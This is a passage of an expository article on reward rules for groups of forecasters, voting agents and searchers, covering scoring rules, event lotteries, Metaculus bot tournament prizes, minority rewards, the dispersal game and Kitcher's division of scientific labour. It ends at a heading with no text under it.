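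A sponsor with a fixed fund can give each of *n* forecasters a stake of 1/*n* of the fund. To keep truthful reporting optimal, it must still subtract the average score from each forecaster's score rather than divide each score by the total, although both methods make the payments add up to the fund. Witkowski and colleagues consider a forecaster that believes the probability of an event is 0.5 and faces a rival that reports 1. If each receives its own quadratic score divided by the sum of the two, the forecaster expects 71% of the fund for reporting 0.5 and 74% for reporting 0.8. If the event does not happen, the rival scores zero and the forecaster receives the whole fund with either report. If the event happens, the forecaster receives a larger share for reporting 0.8.

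### A lottery for each question

Some prizes, such as a job or a title, can't be divided. Witkowski and colleagues prove that if a contest always picks the same winner from the same reports and outcomes, honesty can't be strictly the best policy. With a finite number of yes-or-no questions, there are only finitely many sets of outcomes in which a given forecaster could win. But the forecaster can choose from infinitely many reports, so two different reports must win in exactly the same cases. If one of them is honest, the forecaster has no reason to prefer it to the other.

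They therefore choose the winner by lottery. For a single event, forecaster *i* wins with probability

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (*s*ᵢ − the average score of the others).

These probabilities are never negative and add up to 1. The formula is the previous rule with chances of winning in place of money, and it is truthful for the same reason. In the example with ten forecasters, the one that moves from 0.6 to 0.61 now wins with probability 10.08% if the event happens and 9.88% if it doesn't. Weighted by its true belief of 0.6, its chance of winning is 9.999%, slightly lower than the 10% it had for reporting honestly.

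But the lottery barely favours good forecasters. With *n* forecasters, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, which is 2% when there are 100. Averaging each forecaster's chances over many questions and then drawing one winner doesn't raise this limit. Witkowski and colleagues instead hold a separate lottery for each question, award a point to its winner, and give the prize to the forecaster with the most points. The most accurate forecaster's chance of winning then approaches 1 as the number of independent questions grows. Honesty stays optimal as long as forecasters don't think that information about one question is informative about another.

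The method needs a very large number of questions. Even a perfect forecaster among 99 hopeless ones wins each point with a probability of only 2%, and one of the 99 may win more points by chance. In the original guarantee, the number of questions required grew roughly with the square of the number of forecasters, *n*. Frongillo and colleagues reduced this growth to *n* log *n* and proved that the method can't do better. Suppose an organiser has 100 forecasters and wants to be 95% sure of picking one whose accuracy is within 0.1 of the best on the quadratic scale. By Frongillo and colleagues' formulas, about 440,000 questions are enough for the lotteries. If all the forecasters reported honestly anyway, choosing the highest total score would need only about 1,500.

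Frongillo and colleagues offer a compromise that makes the choice of winner less sensitive to any one report. Forecasters may still distort their reports, but only by a small amount that the organiser can limit in advance, and the number of questions again grows only with log *n*. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) extends the lotteries to settings where the organiser selects a forecaster repeatedly, and honest reporting remains exactly optimal.

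In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) know of no significant contest that has used either method, and they think organisers dislike choosing winners at random. They propose scoring each forecaster against the combination of its peers' forecasts that best fits the outcomes. On real forecasting data, these scores predicted forecasters' later performance better than ordinary scores did. But they don't prove that honesty is optimal under this scoring, and an agent rewarded for being close to its peers may have a reason to repeat an error it expects them to share.

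### Honesty without a reason to differ

Weighted-score wagering and event lotteries encourage truthful reports because another agent's report can change how much an agent receives, but not which report is best for it. This also removes the incentive to differ from other agents. If ten copies of an agent each believe an event has a 0.6 probability, the sponsor gets the same 0.6 forecast ten times.

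The same is true of the agents' choice of what to study. Suppose one document would leave a forecaster 80% sure of the answer and another would leave it 70% sure. Its expected quadratic scores would be 0.84 and 0.79. In a lottery among ten forecasters, reading the first document instead of the second raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point, however many of the others read the first. All ten therefore read the first document, as they would under full pay.

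### How one AI tournament divides its fund

Metaculus runs three forecasting tournaments a year for AI programs, or bots, each with 300 to 500 questions and a $50,000 prize fund. The bots are now close to the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that 274 bots took part that summer and that a team of the best ten finished 0.26 points per question behind a team of ten professionals, a difference that chance could easily explain.

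Metaculus uses a standard prize formula unless a competition's page gives a different one. The formula starts with a proper score, the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The forecaster's Peer score on a question is 100 times the difference between this logarithm and the average of the other forecasters' logarithms. Peer scores on each question add up to zero, so up to this point the method follows Kilgour and Gerchak.

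Metaculus then adds up each forecaster's Peer scores over all the questions, sets negative totals to zero, squares the rest, and divides the fund in proportion to the squares. Sylvain explains in *New Tournament Scoring* that payments in proportion to the totals themselves would have spread the money too thinly. In tests on past tournaments, squaring gave the best forecaster an average of 21% of the fund and the top ten 73%. Under an earlier formula, a single user sometimes took more than 90%, according to Metaculus' *Introducing Simpler Fairer Tournament Scores*.

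Metaculus calls the current method "essentially proper" for a large enough number of independent questions. Identical bots are a hard test of that claim. Suppose ten bots each estimate a 60% probability on a single question. If they all report 60%, every total is zero and the formula doesn't determine how to divide the fund, so assume that Metaculus would give each bot a tenth of it. If one bot reports 61% while the other nine report 60%, and the event happens, that bot gets a Peer score of about 1.7 and the others fall just below zero. It then takes the whole fund because it has the only positive total. Its expected share is therefore 60% of the fund, the same as if only first place won a prize.

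Adding more questions helps very little here. Suppose there are 400 independent questions and all ten bots believe each event has a 60% chance of happening. Nine report 60% on every question, and one reports 61%. That bot outscores the others and takes the whole prize if at least 243 of the events happen, which has a probability of about 40%. Its expected share is therefore about 40% of the prize, compared with 10% if it reported honestly.

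Bots with different beliefs still have an incentive to exaggerate, though a weaker one. The average of a squared total equals the square of the average total plus the total's variance, so the formula rewards volatile scores as well as high ones. If a bot slightly exaggerates its difference from the other bots' view, it barely lowers its average score and adds volatility. Suppose a bot believes 70% on every question, the others' reports amount to 60%, and the field is so large that the sum of all the squared totals is roughly fixed. With 400 questions, the bot's best report is about 71%. With 60 questions, the size of the fortnightly contests that Metaculus also runs for bots, it is about 77%.

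"Essentially proper" therefore fairly describes a long tournament among bots that clearly differ in skill, but not one among near-copies. It is unclear how similar the entries are, but many bots may use the same model because Metaculus provides a template bot and free credits for models from a few companies.

Metaculus allows each user only one bot that can win prizes. Without that limit, the owner of two of the ten identical bots could submit 61% from one and 59% from the other, and collect nearly the whole fund whether or not the event happened.

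## A crowd that votes after choosing what evidence to study

Under the payment rules that encourage honest forecasts in contests, every forecaster reads the same document. This is wasteful when the evidence is scattered, because a group whose members have studied different things can be right far more often than any one of them. Mann and Helbing (2017), in *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence*, ask which reward makes agents study different evidence.

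Their model concerns a yes-or-no question, such as whether national output will grow faster than its trend next year. The answer depends on *n* factors. Each factor *x*ᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others, and has a weight *w*ᵢ that measures its importance. The answer is yes if

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

is positive, and no if it is negative. Each agent studies one factor and votes yes if it is +1 and no if it is −1. The majority vote is the group's answer. Once the truth is known, agents collect their rewards, and those who earn less copy the choices of those who earn more. If the share of agents on each factor matched its weight, the group would always be right, because the vote would add up the same sum as the truth.

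Mann and Helbing compare three rewards for a correct vote, each a function of *z*, the share of agents who voted correctly. They call the equal split "market rewards". The table shows where agents settle when there are 10,000 factors with randomly drawn weights.

| Reward | Pay for a correct vote | Factors that agents study | How often the group is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pay | 1 | Almost all study the most important one | About 51% |
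| Equal split | 1/*z* | The most important 10% | About 65% |
| Minority rewards | 1 if *z* is below 1/2, otherwise 0 | All of them, in proportion to importance | Close to 100% |

If the agents ignored importance and spread evenly over all the factors, the group would be right about 80% of the time, so with this many factors the equal split does worse than giving agents no incentive to choose one factor over another. The differences are small for simple questions with fewer than ten factors, where the group is right more than 90% of the time under all three rewards.

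### The earlier case for the equal split

Mann and Helbing took the basic model and the first two rewards from *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy* (Hong, Page and Riolo, 2012), which had found that groups are more accurate under the equal split than under full pay. Hong and colleagues simulated 101 agents that could study several factors at a cost and learned from experience how to vote. With five equally important factors, the group was right 96% of the time under the equal split and 87% under full pay, although individual agents were right about 69% of the time under both. Full pay gave agents no reason to prefer one factor to another, so they drifted into an uneven spread across the factors. Under the equal split, a neglected factor paid more, which drew agents back to it.

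The two findings are compatible. In Mann and Helbing's results, the equal split also beats full pay, by 65% to 51%, but both fall far short of what the group could achieve. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that their groups reached only about 90% under the equal split when there were nine factors of random importance, and they concluded that it produces too little diversity.

### Why the equal split spreads attention too little

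Splitting the reward equally among correct agents works when there are three factors. If one factor outweighs the other two combined, it alone decides the answer and everyone should study it. Otherwise, the answer is the one that at least two of the three factors favor. Each factor then matches the answer three-quarters of the time, and agents spread evenly because they can expect a larger reward from studying a less crowded factor.

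Problems first appear with four factors, in a case that Hong and colleagues solve exactly. Suppose one main factor has weight 2 and three minor factors have weight 1 each. The answer follows the main factor unless all three minor ones oppose it, which happens one time in eight. The main factor is right 7/8 of the time, and each minor one is right 5/8 of the time. If 40% of agents study the main factor and 20% study each minor one, the group is always right, because the agents studying the main factor are outvoted only when all three minor factors oppose it.

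Agents won't stay at that allocation under the equal split. Relative to an average expected reward of 1, agents on the main factor expect 1.22 and those on a minor factor expect 0.85. Agents therefore move to the main factor until it has 72% of them and each minor factor has about 9%. Everyone then expects 1, but the agents on the main factor are a majority, so the group is right 7/8 of the time, no more often than a single agent who studied only the main factor.

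The equal split pays agents more for being right when few others are, but it also pays them for being right with the majority, when the group didn't need their votes. Agents who study the main factor earn all their income from being right with the majority.

With thousands of factors, the extra pay almost disappears. Votes based on many independent factors divide nearly evenly on almost every question, so *z* stays within a few percentage points of 1/2 and the reward for a correct vote stays close to 2. The equal split then differs little from full pay. To a good approximation, the differences between agents' expected rewards depend only on

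(chance of being right − chance of being wrong) − (share of agents on the same factor).

With 10,000 factors, the most important one is right about 50.7% of the time, so the first bracket is 1.4 percentage points. For a factor half as important, it is 0.7 points. The two factors give equal rewards only if an extra 0.7% of all agents choose the more important one, which is 70 times the average share of 0.01% per factor. All the agents therefore choose from roughly the top 12% of factors, close to the 10% in Mann and Helbing's simulation.

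Hong and colleagues also tried a steeper split, paying in proportion to one over the square of the number of correct agents, and found a small improvement over the equal split. In the approximation above, squaring doubles the weight of the second bracket, so agents would cover about 17% of the 10,000 factors and the group's accuracy would rise by about three percentage points.

### Paying only a correct minority

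When a question has two possible answers, the group is wrong exactly when fewer than half the agents are correct. Agents therefore earn minority rewards only on questions the group gets wrong.

In the four-factor case, suppose 72% of agents start on the main factor. The group is wrong when all three minor factors oppose the main one. Agents on the minor factors earn the reward in those cases, while agents on the main factor never earn anything. Agents leave the main factor until fewer than half remain on it, and the errors stop.

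If too many agents leave the main factor, the reward gives them an incentive to return. With 10% of agents on the main factor and 30% on each minor one, the group is wrong whenever exactly two minor factors oppose the main one, which happens 3/8 of the time. Agents on the main factor collect the reward in all of those cases, or 3/8 of the time, while agents on any given minor factor collect it only 1/8 of the time.

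Mann and Helbing found that changing the cutoff from one half to 40% or 60% made the group less accurate. With a cutoff of 60%, agents can still earn rewards when the group is narrowly right, and with 40% they earn nothing when it is narrowly wrong.

### Gaining from the group's mistakes

Mann and Helbing assume that agents vote as their evidence indicates. In the four-factor case, the equal split gives agents an incentive to do so. With 72% of agents on the main factor, an agent that voted against its own factor would expect a reward of about 0.45 instead of 1. As in the betting pools, honest voting earns more because agents have different evidence.

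Minority rewards are less safe. With the same 72% on the main factor, an agent that studies that factor and votes honestly earns nothing. If it votes the opposite way, it gives an answer that it thinks has only a 12.5% chance of being correct, but it earns a reward one time in eight, as often as an agent that studies a minor factor.

The group can still reach the right answer. In *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines*, Wang, Su and Plotkin (2026) let agents adopt strategies that vote against their evidence, and use a reward they call feedback. With yes as +1 and no as −1, an agent receives its vote multiplied by the difference between the truth and the group's answer. Everyone gets zero if the group is right. If the group is wrong, correct agents gain 2 and the others lose 2. Correct agents therefore receive more than incorrect ones on the same questions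 as under minority rewards, and agents who copy peers with higher rewards respond only to such differences. Wang and colleagues argue that a large, varied population rewarded this way reaches full accuracy on any question whose answer depends on a weighted sum.

In the four-factor case, for example, 49% of agents might study the main factor and vote honestly, 10% might study it and vote against it, and the rest might split evenly among the minor factors. The group would be right every time, although a tenth of its members voted against their own beliefs.

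A larger problem is that, under minority rewards, agents earn nothing unless the group makes a mistake. One agent in a large crowd can't cause a mistake, but someone who controls many agents can. Suppose 100 agents are in the ideal arrangement, and one owner controls the 40 on the main factor. The group is always right, so the owner earns nothing. If the owner has 15 of its agents vote against the main factor, the group is wrong whenever exactly two minor factors oppose it, which happens 3/8 of the time, and the owner's other 25 agents are rewarded each time. The owner would profit until enough other agents moved to the main factor.

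Mann and Helbing expect agents to move on to unsolved problems once a group is accurate and its rewards run out. This would keep agents doing useful work, but it wouldn't stop an owner from creating errors. The feedback reward reduces the incentive to do so. Someone who owned all 100 agents would lose from every group error, because more agents would be wrong than right. The owner of 40 would still gain, since 25 of its agents would each win 2 and only 15 would each lose 2.

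### The number of agents and questions

The accuracy of nearly 100% assumes an unlimited population. Mann and Helbing also tested finite groups whose members always switch to the best available factor, and found that minority rewards beat the other two as long as there were no more than ten factors per agent. But under the model's assumptions, a thousand agents facing 10,000 factors can't be right more than about 67% of the time, even with the best possible division of labour.

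A group of copies of one program that can't communicate has to be even larger, because the copies have to choose their factors at random. If each of 10,000 copies picks one of 10,000 factors with a probability proportional to the factor's weight, some factors get several copies and others get none. The group is then correct about 77% of the time. Reaching 97% takes about a million copies.

Agents in the model also respond to exact average rewards. Real agents would have to estimate these from experience. With 10,000 factors, they would need about 20,000 resolved questions to tell the most important factor from a useless one with reasonable confidence. Under minority rewards, this evidence gets scarcer as the group improves, because fewer questions produce any reward.

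The sponsor must also eventually learn the correct answers, and Mann and Helbing exclude questions where this never happens. If the sponsor used the majority's answer in place of the truth, minority rewards would not work, because the minority would always be marked wrong.

The assumption that the factors are independent matters less. Mann and Helbing show that the ideal arrangement remains stable when factors are correlated, as long as the number of effectively independent factors keeps growing with the total number of factors. A thousand news sites repeating one agency's report would count as a single factor.

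Mann and Helbing suggest that traders in stock and prediction markets neglect weak evidence for the same reason that agents do under the equal split. The model gives only limited support for this because its agents, unlike traders, can't combine several kinds of evidence, stake more when they are more confident, or react to prices.

### Agents that see earlier votes

Agents in these models vote without seeing the others' votes. *Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition* (Mann, 2022) studies agents that vote one after another, each with some private evidence and knowledge of all earlier votes. When every correct agent gets the full reward, later agents tend to follow earlier ones. This makes the average agent more accurate, but the majority is wrong more often because a few early mistakes can mislead everyone who follows.

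Mann derives the reward that restores independent voting. Suppose each agent's private evidence is right two-thirds of the time. If earlier agents voted independently, each vote for yes doubles the odds that yes is correct. Halving the reward for yes each time someone votes for it exactly cancels this advantage, so the next agent does best to follow its own evidence. A majority of 25 such agents is right about 96% of the time. The sponsor pays less than twice the first agent's reward in total, however many agents vote.

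To set the penalty exactly, the sponsor must know how reliable the agents' evidence is. If the penalty is somewhat too weak or too strong, the majority still does better than under full pay, especially in large groups and on easy questions. If it is far too strong, agents avoid popular answers even when their own evidence supports them, and the majority does worse than under full pay.

Mann says that experiments are needed to find out whether such rewards work in practice. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* reports a related experiment with people. Participants who could see others' answers moved towards the group's average when they earned money for their own accuracy. When their pay depended on the group's accuracy, their answers were more varied and the group did better. This result supports the criticism of full pay, but the experiment didn't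 test minority rewards.

### Questions that one vote cannot settle

For some questions, a single vote fails under any reward. Suppose the answer is yes exactly when two factors point the same way. Neither factor alone gives any information about the answer, and no weighted sum of the two gets every case right. Wang and colleagues found that a single vote under the feedback reward did no better than chance in simulations of such questions.

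Dividing about 10,000 agents into 101 groups, letting each group vote, and then taking a majority of the groups' verdicts gave much better results. Agents earned or lost something only if the overall answer was wrong and their own vote could have changed their group's verdict. On four test questions with two factors each, the population was right 92% to 97% of the time. A harder question with six factors needed more layers of voting. The best arrangement with two layers was right 57% of the time, compared with 87% for three layers and 90% for four. But the population learns more slowly with each extra layer, because rewards become rarer when an agent's vote must be able to change the verdict at every level below the final one.

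## Searchers who choose sites without talking to each other

A group that searches keeps everything its members find, whereas a group that votes has to settle on one answer. Searchers therefore waste effort only when two of them find the same thing. Collet and Korman study how payment affects this duplication in a model they call the dispersal game.

### The dispersal game

Each of *k* identical agents picks one of several sites without knowing what the others pick, and can't switch afterwards. All the agents know the value *v*(*x*) of each site *x*. The group is judged by its coverage. Collet and Korman imagine foragers who pool what they bring home and reward each finder with social status. The foragers must decide how much status to give when several of them come back with the same thing.

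Because the agents can't coordinate, Collet and Korman compare only shared strategies, in which every agent visits site *x* with the same probability *p*(*x*). They set aside the equilibria in which agents divide up the sites, since the number of these grows exponentially with the number of agents. All *k* agents miss site *x* with probability (1 − *p*(*x*))ᵏ, so the expected coverage is

Cover(*p*) = the sum, over all sites *x*, of *v*(*x*) × (1 − (1 − *p*(*x*))ᵏ).

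In the earlier example with two agents and findings worth 3 and 2, suppose each agent chooses A, the better finding, with probability *p*. The formula gives a coverage of 2 + 6*p* − 5*p*², which is largest at *p* = 3/5. The equal split leads to *p* = 4/5, as before. Under the exclusive reward, the expected reward is 3(1 − *p*) for choosing A and 2*p* for choosing B, so agents are indifferent at *p* = 3/5, the value that maximizes coverage.

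| Payment when both agents pick the same site | Chance that each picks A | Expected coverage | Expected total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full value to each | 100% | 3 | 6 |
| Half the value to each (equal split) | 80% | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| Nothing (exclusive reward) | 60% | 3.80 | 2.40 |
| Each is fined the site's value | 50% | 3.75 | 0 |

Two agents who could coordinate would collect 5, which is 1.40 more than they collect under the equal split. Of that shortfall, 1.20 comes from the lack of communication and would remain under any payment rule. The equal split itself accounts for the other 0.20.

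### Why the exclusive reward gives the best coverage

Suppose all the agents slightly raise their probability of visiting site *x*. Coverage of that site then grows at the rate

*k* × *v*(*x*) × (1 − *p*(*x*))ᵏ⁻¹.

Under the exclusive reward, an agent at site *x* receives *v*(*x*) only if the other *k* − 1 agents stay away, so its expected payoff is *v*(*x*) × (1 − *p*(*x*))ᵏ⁻¹. The rate at which coverage increases with *p*(*x*) is *k* times this payoff. In the symmetric equilibrium, every site that agents visit has the same expected payoff, and no unvisited site has a higher one. Shifting probability from one site to another therefore can't increase coverage. Since the gain from each site shrinks as agents visit it more often, no other shared strategy does better.

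In equilibrium, each agent visits each site *x* it uses with probability 1 − *α*/*v*(*x*)^(1/(*k* − 1)), where the constant *α* makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, *α* is 1.2, so each agent visits A with probability 60% and B with probability 40%.

Other rules add or subtract something when agents collide, although the group gains nothing from a second visitor. If both agents choose A 60% of the time, the equal split adds 0.90 to the expected payoff at A and 0.40 at B, compared with the exclusive reward. This draws agents towards the more crowded site. A fine equal to the site's value instead subtracts 1.80 at A and 0.80 at B, so agents avoid A too much. As the fine grows without limit, the chance of choosing A falls towards 40%, so agents visit the better site less often than the worse one. Coverage then falls towards 3.60, the same as under the equal split.

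Collet and Korman prove that the exclusive reward is the only rule of this kind that yields the best coverage for every set of site values. Other rules can match it in special cases, such as when all sites have the same value. For the proof, they suppose that some other rule always produced the same visiting probabilities as the exclusive reward. The expected payoff at a site would then be a polynomial in *v*(*x*)^(1/(*k* − 1)) of degree at most *k* − 1, which can take the same value for at most *k* − 1 different site values. But if there are many sites with slightly different values, agents visit at least 2*k* of them, and all of these would need the same expected payoff, which is impossible.

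The equilibrium is also evolutionarily stable, meaning that a small minority using any other strategy would earn less than the rest. Collet and Korman speculate that a species whose members fight over food might therefore cover its territory better than a more peaceful competitor. The exclusive payoff equals what the group would lose without the agent, which is called a difference reward in multi-agent learning.

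### How much the group can lose

A simple shared strategy recovers most of what full coordination would. If each of *k* agents picks at random among the *k* most valuable sites, the probability that at least one agent visits any one of those sites is 1 − (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ. This is 75% for two agents and falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63%, as the number of agents grows. The best shared strategy, and hence the exclusive reward, always yields more than 63% of what coordinated agents would collect.

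The equal split has a weaker guarantee. In any equilibrium, whether or not searchers randomize, the group gets at least half of the best achievable coverage, so the price of anarchy (the best achievable coverage divided by the coverage in the worst equilibrium) is at most 2. This follows from a theorem about a broad class of games in Vetta's *Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies* (2002).

Korman and Rodeh (2018) give a short version of the proof in *Multi-Round Cooperative Search Games with Multiple Players*. It starts with *k* agents in equilibrium and adds *k* imaginary newcomers, one at a time, at the sites used in the best coordinated arrangement. Each newcomer would receive at least as much reward as it adds to coverage, because the equal split gives it the whole value of an unvisited site and a share of a visited one. The proof then pairs each newcomer with a different original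 agent. That agent could have moved to the newcomer's site and received at least as much there, since fewer agents would have been present. In equilibrium the agent gains nothing by moving, so its current reward is at least what the newcomer adds. The newcomers together therefore add no more than the original agents' total reward, which under the equal split equals the original coverage. So the best arrangement has at most twice the coverage of the equilibrium.

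The equal split can come close to this limit. Suppose ten agents face one site worth 10 and nine sites worth 1 each. If all ten choose the big site, each earns 1 and would earn no more elsewhere, so they stay and collect 10 out of a possible 19. Under the exclusive reward, each agent has about a 29% chance of visiting the big site and about an 8% chance of visiting each small one. They collect 14.7 on average, and the sponsor pays out only 4.8.

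### Searching for several rounds

Korman and Rodeh extend the game to a treasure hidden in one of several boxes. Searchers know how likely each box is to hold it, open one box per round, and earn a reward only if they are the first to find it. This makes a coordinated schedule harder to sustain. Suppose two searchers have two rounds to search four boxes, whose chances of holding the treasure are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. One searcher should open the first box and then the third, while the other opens the second and then the fourth. But even under the exclusive reward, the second searcher does better by opening the third box in round one, before its partner gets there, and the second box in round two. Its chance of finding the treasure rises from 40% to 50%, while the pair's chance falls from 100% to 90%.

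The exclusive reward is still the best choice. Korman and Rodeh prove that no rule that treats the searchers alike has a lower price of anarchy, even if it gives larger rewards for early finds. In the worst case, the price of anarchy is 1/(1 − (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ), or about 1.58 for a large group, however many rounds there are. They also point out that if a searcher breaks down under a fixed schedule, nobody opens its assigned boxes, whereas under a shared random strategy any of the others may still open them.

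### What the exclusive reward costs

Under the exclusive reward, two agents who choose the same site both earn nothing, even if their findings are correct. This happens 52% of the time in the 3-and-2 game. Each agent expects 1.20, compared with 1.80 under the equal split, so agents with high search costs may not take part. The sponsor can raise the average to 1.80 by multiplying every reward by 1.5. This doesn't change the agents' choices, so they still have a 52% chance of earning nothing. The sponsor then spends 3.60, as under the equal split, but gets coverage of 3.80 instead of 3.60.

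Paccagnan and Marden (2018) note in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* that the equal split is the only rule that balances the budget in every case, meaning that payments match the value found. No rule of this kind can therefore both balance the budget and always give the best coverage.

One agent can also wipe out another's pay by copying it. The copier earns nothing either, so an agent with a better site to visit has reason not to copy, but one with no other site worth visiting loses nothing by it. The sponsor has a stronger motive. If it secretly enters its own agent to submit the same finding, it saves the entire reward, whereas under the equal split it would save only half.

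The exclusive reward is also sensitive to the number of agents. If a third agent joins the 3-and-2 game and all three keep choosing A 60% of the time, coverage rises from 3.80 to 4.38 but their total pay falls from 2.40 to 1.73. Any one of them could earn 25% more by always choosing B. Korman and Rodeh show that with other site values, the gain from switching after one extra agent joins can be arbitrarily large. Under the equal split, if agents use the equilibrium strategy for *k* agents and *m* more join them, no agent can increase its payoff by more than a factor of 1 + *m*/*k*. When one agent joins a hundred, the gain is at most 1%.

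The case for the exclusive reward also depends on every agent being able to reach every site. Suppose Agent 1 can search A or B, but Agent 2 can only search A or do nothing. Under the exclusive reward, Agent 1 may settle on A and earn 3. Agent 2 then gains nothing by searching A too, so it stays idle, and nobody collects B. Under the equal split, Agent 2 always searches A because half of 3 is better than nothing. Agent 1 then chooses B, where it earns 2 instead of 1.5, and together they collect all 5.

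Paccagnan and Marden study the general case, in which each agent has its own list of options and the agents settle into definite choices. They find that the exclusive reward guarantees half of the best possible coverage, and the equal split guarantees slightly more, *n*/(2*n* − 1) for up to *n* agents. The best rule they can design guarantees 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. So the exclusive reward suits a team of specialists less well than it suits identical searchers with identical options, such as copies of one program given the same list of sites.

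### When the next site is some distance away

In the dispersal game, agents know all the sites and can reach them equally easily. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) puts the sites on a line, so that exploring takes time. Two agents start at a familiar site that yields 1 per step. A richer site *d* steps away, with nothing in between, yields *R* per step, but agents learn about it only by reaching it. Neither site runs out. Agents on the same site split its yield equally, so the pair's total reward is its coverage added up over time. The model discounts later rewards, which gives the agents a limited horizon, such as 5,000 steps.

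Each agent has a fixed exploration rate, *ε*. At each step, it moves to a random neighbouring position with probability *ε*; otherwise, it heads for, or stays at, the best site it has visited. The rate doesn't change after the agent finds the richer site, so an agent with a higher rate finds that site sooner but also wanders away from it more often.

For a lone agent, the best rate is either zero or some intermediate value. The best rate rises as the richer site gets further away, because finding the site takes more exploration, then drops abruptly to zero when the trip is no longer worthwhile.

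With two agents, Wolfe and Plotkin distinguish equilibria from outcomes that are only locally stable, meaning that neither agent gains from a small change in its own exploration rate. They think local stability fits animals better, since evolution and simple learning tend to work through small changes. When the richer site is at least two steps away, it is always locally stable for both agents to stay put. An agent that starts to explore at a small rate *ε* loses reward at home roughly in proportion to *ε*. To reach a site *d* steps away, it must take at least *d* steps in the right direction, each with a probability of at most *ε*, so its expected gain is at most proportional to *ε* to the power *d*. Because *d* is at least two, the loss is larger than the gain when *ε* is small enough. When the richer site is four steps away, an agent takes about 1,000 steps on average to find it at an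 exploration rate of 30%, and about 800 million at a rate of 1%.

The pair would still earn more if one agent explored at any nonzero rate. A single agent at home collects the whole yield there, so the second adds nothing by staying, and anything it collects at the richer site adds to the pair's total.

A lone agent that adjusts its rate in small steps would also get stuck at zero, so the equal split doesn't cause this trap. Splitting makes exploration more attractive, because an agent whose competitor stays at home gets only half the yield there, which makes the richer site relatively twice as valuable to it. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that both agents staying at home is an equilibrium only if *R* is at most half the level at which a lone agent would start exploring. Under full pay, each agent would face the same problem as a lone agent.

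The table shows outcomes when the richer site is four steps away and yields 2.1 per step, with a horizon of 5,000 steps.

| Outcome | Exploration rates | Pair's total reward | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay | 0 and 0 | 5,000 | No, only locally stable |
| Both explore | 28% and 28% | 9,357 | Yes |
| One explores | 30% and 0 | 11,082 | Yes |

If both agents stay, each earns 2,500. Either could earn more than 6,000 by switching directly to a rate of 30%, but not by raising its rate gradually from zero. The factor-of-2 guarantee covers only equilibria, so it doesn't apply here.

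From 83% of starting points, two agents that adjust their rates in small steps both end up exploring. They then collect 84% of what they would if only one explored, because both spend time travelling, the familiar site is often empty, and they have to share the richer one. Copies of one program also can't choose different fixed rates, so they can't directly reach the better outcome, where only one explores.

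Wolfe and Plotkin repeated the calculation for distances of 2 to 30 steps and values of *R* from 2.1 to 20. When the richer site is far away or only slightly better, in equilibrium both agents stay where they are. In intermediate cases one explores, and when the site is close or much better, both do. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, 48% of the combinations had an equilibrium that was worse for the pair than some other locally stable outcome. The share fell to 27% with a horizon of 5,000 steps and 14% with a million. Moving to the better outcome would usually leave one agent worse off, and both would gain in fewer than 1% of the combinations.

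These results depend partly on the agents' inefficient way of exploring. An agent is likely to turn back after each exploratory step, whereas one that committed to a trip could reach a site four steps away in four steps. Wolfe and Plotkin acknowledge that committing to trips may work better. They also tried a simpler model without a line, in which each trip has only a cost and a chance of success. It had the same kinds of stable outcomes at the one setting they tested, but its costs and chances came from the same step-by-step wandering.

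Two agents that both explore can earn more if a simple signal tells each one when the other has reached the richer site, and each can then change its exploration rate. In the example, the only remaining equilibrium is for both agents to explore at a rate of 36% until one succeeds, after which the other stops exploring. The pair earns 11,362, more than any pair of fixed rates can achieve. Identical agents can play this equilibrium because they start with the same rate and take different roles only after one happens to arrive first.

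The signal often fails to remove the problem, however. There were 925 combinations in which both agents exploring was the worst equilibrium and a better stable outcome existed, and the signal eliminated that equilibrium in 149 of them, or about one in six. It can't help when both agents stay at home, because neither reaches the richer site to trigger it.

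## Scientists who share credit for a discovery

In the dispersal game, every searcher finds whatever is at its site, so a second visitor adds nothing. Some duplication is useful in science, because a researcher can work on a problem for years and fail, and a second researcher improves the chance that somebody solves it. Philosophers and economists have asked whether researchers who only want credit end up with roughly the right amount of duplication.

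### Kitcher's chemists

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work, so if each chemist picks the more promising method, they all pick X-rays. They then never find the structure if only model-building can reveal it.

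In one version of the example, a method used by *n* chemists succeeds with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)). Here *p* is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort, and *k* determines how quickly adding chemists brings the probability close to *p*. Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so the chance that either succeeds is the sum of their chances. If *k* is 0.2 and *p* is 50% for X-rays and 30% for models, 20 chemists who all use X-rays have a 49% chance of success. The best division puts 11 on X-rays and 9 on models, which raises the chance to 69.5%.

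Now suppose the chemists care only about winning a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. Each chemist's chance of winning is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it, so the lottery works like an equal split. If all 20 use X-rays, each has a 2.5% chance of winning, but the first to switch to models would have a 5.4% chance. Chemists keep switching until 14 use X-rays and 6 use models. The group then has a 68% chance of success, close to the best it could do.

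Sharing credit can fail to spread scientists across methods if a method needs a critical mass of workers. Suppose there are 100 chemists, and each method's chance of success rises slowly at first and levels off at 20 workers. If all of them use X-rays, each has a 0.5% chance of the prize, and one who left to build models alone would have about 0.2%. Nobody leaves, even though the community would succeed 80% of the time if it divided, compared with 50% if it didn't. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole team at once. Here a team of three is enough, because each member's chance would rise to 0.6%.

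A chemist can build models while openly saying that X-rays are more promising, so the prize doesn't reward misreporting. Kitcher also considers scientists who choose between rival theories and want to be remembered as early champions of the one that wins. They divide among the theories in proportion to each theory's probability, as bettors do in a large pool. If championing a theory means publicly endorsing it, some of them endorse a theory they think is probably false.

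### Rewarding only the first discoverer

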